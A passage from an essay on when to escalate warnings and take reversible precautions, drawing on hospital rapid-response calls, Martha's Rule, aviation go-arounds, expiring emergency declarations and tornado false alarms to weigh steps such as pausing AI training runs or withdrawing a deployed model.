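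Blame from colleagues remains a problem. A 2026 review, *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*, still lists fear of retribution as a reason for delay. In *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues (2025) interviewed six nurses at a Canadian hospital, who said they rarely called the team without first asking a colleague. One nurse had wanted only to consult the team, but the switchboard insisted on announcing the call over loudspeakers to the whole hospital, which made a small step public and raised the nurse's F. Another said calling again became easier after team members told her the first call had been fine. Six interviews are too few to show how common these experiences are.

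### Martha's Rule

In England, Martha's Rule now also lets patients and relatives, not only staff, ask a different team for an urgent review if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is listening. It is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after her family had repeatedly told hospital staff they were worried about her condition.

According to NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), hospitals received 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026, 72% of them through the route for families and carers. About a third of the calls concerned an acutely deteriorating patient. The share was 60% for staff calls and 29% for family calls.

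In 2,504 cases, or 19% of all calls, reviewing a deteriorating patient led to a transfer or another change in treatment. A review takes little time and a missed deterioration can be fatal, so callers do not need to be right very often to justify the system.

The figures also show what a judgment trigger can add to a fixed one. Hospitals calculate an early warning score from measurements such as heart rate and temperature. From June 2025 to March 2026, they had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about deteriorating patients. In 81% of those cases the score was too low to require escalation, yet 69% of these patients then had a transfer or a change in treatment. Some might have had the same transfer or change without a call, and NHS England warns against using the data to compare methods of escalation.

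Calls have continued to rise, and Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports a record 1,678 in July 2026, bringing the total to more than 19,000. The health service plans to extend the scheme to every emergency department by March 2028. A pilot at seven hospital trusts worked without additional clinical staff, but it produced only 69 calls in about six months.

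An escalation scheme that receives more calls can also receive more that are unrelated to its purpose. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous nurse writes that a local forerunner of the scheme used to receive five to ten calls a month, mostly from people with genuine worries about a patient. Wider publicity has since brought calls about complaints and waiting times. The nurse recommends giving those callers somewhere else to go, which would protect the reviewers' time without discouraging people who are worried about a patient.

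### Abandoned landings

Airline pilots have a clear rule to go around, which means climbing away and trying again, when an approach is unstable. An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high when it passes a set height. Airlines commonly promise not to punish pilots for going around, and doing so usually only uses some extra fuel and causes a short delay.

Pilots seldom follow the rule. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 4% of approaches are unstable and that only about 3% of those end in a go-around. Out of 10,000 approaches, about 400 are unstable, and pilots abandon about 12 of them.

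*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), the project's final report, attributes this largely to an industry norm of accepting non-compliance. Managers did little about non-compliance, and many pilots thought the criteria unrealistic. The pilots' experience seemed to confirm that view, because nearly every unstable approach ends in a safe landing.

More recent figures mainly cover how often approaches become unstable, rather than what pilots do next. The International Air Transport Association reported that the rate of unstable approaches rose from 13 or 14 per 1,000 flights to more than 35 in May 2020, when the pandemic had left pilots short of practice. That month a Pakistan International Airlines crew continued an approach that was far too high, despite a controller's warnings. The aircraft scraped along the runway with its wheels up before the pilots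 tried to go around, and it crashed, killing 97 of the 99 people on board.

Going around has dangers too. In March 2016 a flydubai airliner crashed at Rostov-on-Don in Russia while its pilots were abandoning a landing, killing all 62 people on board. The Flight Safety Foundation considers failure to go around the leading risk factor in approach and landing accidents, but it warns that airlines need to understand the manoeuvre's risks before encouraging more go-arounds.

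### What a promise of no blame leaves out

Nurses and pilots both had clear criteria and permission to act, but they seem to have held back for different reasons. Many nurses believed the patient was in danger and feared their colleagues' reaction. Hospital managers can promise not to discipline a nurse for calling, but that does not stop a senior doctor from shouting.

Pilots have good reason to fear a missed warning, since they are on the aircraft. The problem seems to be that they judge p, the probability of danger, to be close to zero on any one approach. A no-fault rule lowers F but doesn't correct that estimate. If the criteria are too strict, the airline should change them. If they are sound, it can use flight data to find unstable approaches that ended in a landing and ask the crew about each one, including those where nothing went wrong. Continuing an unstable approach would then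 have a small but certain drawback for the crew.

An AI company could need both remedies. An engineer who pauses a training run has the most to fear from the research lead whose work stops, so the lead should have no say in the engineer's pay or promotion. Managers should also count the alerts that met the criteria for a pause but did not lead to one. Without that count, they can't tell whether pauses are rare because the systems are safe or because staff are afraid to pause them.

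### Steps that end by themselves

An official who has ordered a restriction has a reason to keep it going. If the official lifts it and a disaster follows, people will know whom to blame, whereas the damage from continuing it is familiar and people may have stopped complaining. Suppose the official's penalty is 0.1 units for continuing the restriction needlessly and 10 for lifting it too soon. The official will then extend it whenever the probability of danger is above about 1%.

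Automatic expiry is meant to counter this, but its effect depends on who can renew the step. The writer Becky Little recounts that in the 1970s a US Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force, including one President Truman had declared. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it.

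Presidents routinely renew national emergencies. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counts 48 in force. The oldest dates from November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, and the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists its most recent renewal in November 2025. Many of these emergencies provide the legal basis for economic sanctions, so a president who let one lapse could end a policy that Congress supports. But the president, who already holds the emergency powers, can extend them just by issuing a notice.

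Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* notes that Congress voted twice to end the emergency President Trump declared in 2019 to fund a border wall. Trump vetoed both resolutions, and Congress lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Diamond (2026) argues in *One Emergency After Another* that Congress and the courts must do more to restrain the president's use of such powers.

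Expiry constrains a government more when another body must approve renewal, as in Spain and South Africa. Canada's Emergencies Act ends a public order emergency after 30 days unless the government extends it with Parliament's approval, and it requires an inquiry afterwards. The government declared such an emergency in February 2022, during protests that blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings, and revoked it after nine days. The prospect of an inquiry may have encouraged restraint, though the police had cleared the blockades by then.

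Officials can still get around a time limit by issuing a new declaration. Wisconsin law limits a governor's emergency declaration to 60 days unless the legislature extends it. During the pandemic, Governor Tony Evers issued a series of new declarations, until the state's supreme court ruled in March 2021 that he had exceeded his power.

These cases suggest that a different person or body should approve any extension of an AI restriction, and that an official should need new evidence to reissue a lapsed order. The time limit must also be long enough for investigators to gather that evidence. If an order ends after a day but a proper test of the model takes a week, reviewers will have to decide on the same evidence as before.

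### Four steps against an AI danger

The table applies the four questions to steps that a developer or a government might take.

| Step | Time to undo | Cost while it lasts | Ends by itself? | Trust lost if needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing a training run | Hours | Idle hardware and a later release | Yes, if the order sets a restart time | Little outside the company |
| Limiting access to vetted users | Hours | Everyone else goes without the model | Only with an expiry date | Some, especially if the choice of users looks unfair |
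| Withdrawing a deployed model | Hours for the service, longer for customers' work | Interrupted work and lost sales | Only with an expiry date | Much, among customers |
| Warning the public | Minutes to send a correction, which some people will miss | Fear and needless precautions | No | Possibly the most |

Pausing a training run is the best of these first steps, as long as the developer has saved a recent copy of the model. In an invented example, a run uses 50,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each, so a 12-hour pause wastes $1.8 million. That is a lot for an engineer to explain, but the company bears the loss, which stops growing when the run restarts. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were larger versions of this step.

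Limiting access is easiest before release, when nobody relies on the model yet. A developer that starts with vetted users can admit more as evidence of safety builds up.

An engineer can switch a withdrawn model back on in minutes, but customers may need much longer to repair the work its withdrawal interrupted, and some will have moved to a competitor. The government's June order against Anthropic had no end date, so customers could not tell whether to wait or rebuild their systems. If the danger comes from one function, such as running code, the developer could switch off only that function.

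A public warning is the hardest step to take back. It may also help attackers, for example by revealing that a model's safeguards can be bypassed. When danger is unlikely, an official can warn the people who need to act, such as security staff at banks, and wait for stronger evidence before warning the public. Nuclear plant operators do something similar when they declare an Alert.

### When people or rivals depend on the model

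The more people rely on a model, the harder it is to undo the effects of withdrawing it. If a hospital uses it to sort urgent cases, even an hour without it could hurt someone. Developers can limit the damage in advance by keeping an older model available, and governments can require critical services to have a substitute.

A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, because anyone with a copy can keep running it. The developer can take a reversible step before publication by delaying it, but has no reversible step left afterward.

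Competition also makes a pause less reversible, since a company can't recover time it has lost to a rival. If the rival is building a model with the same danger, society's M might fall from 49 to 5, raising its threshold for the small first step from 0.5% to about 5%. A pause of a few hours hardly changes a company's position, which is another reason to begin with one.

### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

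Steps that do little harm justify many false alarms. At society's threshold of 0.5%, officials would take the step about 196 times when there was no danger for every time there was. The total harm would be tolerable if each false alarm did only 0.25 in harm. But if each one also made people less willing to respond, and that lost trust did society another 0.75 in harm, F would return to 1 and the threshold to 2%.

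Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence on this question, because about three-quarters of those in the United States are false alarms and the share varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes since 1986 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms, even after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

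Survey results differ from the casualty figures. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with their counties' false-alarm records. People's beliefs about how common false alarms were did not match the actual share, and those in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say they took shelter. People may act differently in a storm than they say in a survey, so the casualty figures deserve more weight. But areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the casualty study could not measure, such as how easily people can reach a shelter.

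An experiment can isolate the effect of false alarms. PreventionWeb describes one from the University of Washington, in which false alarms made participants less likely to follow weather warnings. The effect was modest, and slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not help much. Participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the warning included a probability.

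False alarms about AI might do more harm than false tornado warnings. People can check a tornado warning by looking at the sky or at the damage in the next town, but few can check whether a model was dangerous, so if nothing happens they may conclude that officials exaggerated. Most of the early steps, however, would reach only engineers and managers, who can see the evidence and learn why an alert was mistaken. An official who has to warn the public at a 5% chance of danger should state that number, so that people know beforehand that the alarm will probably be false.
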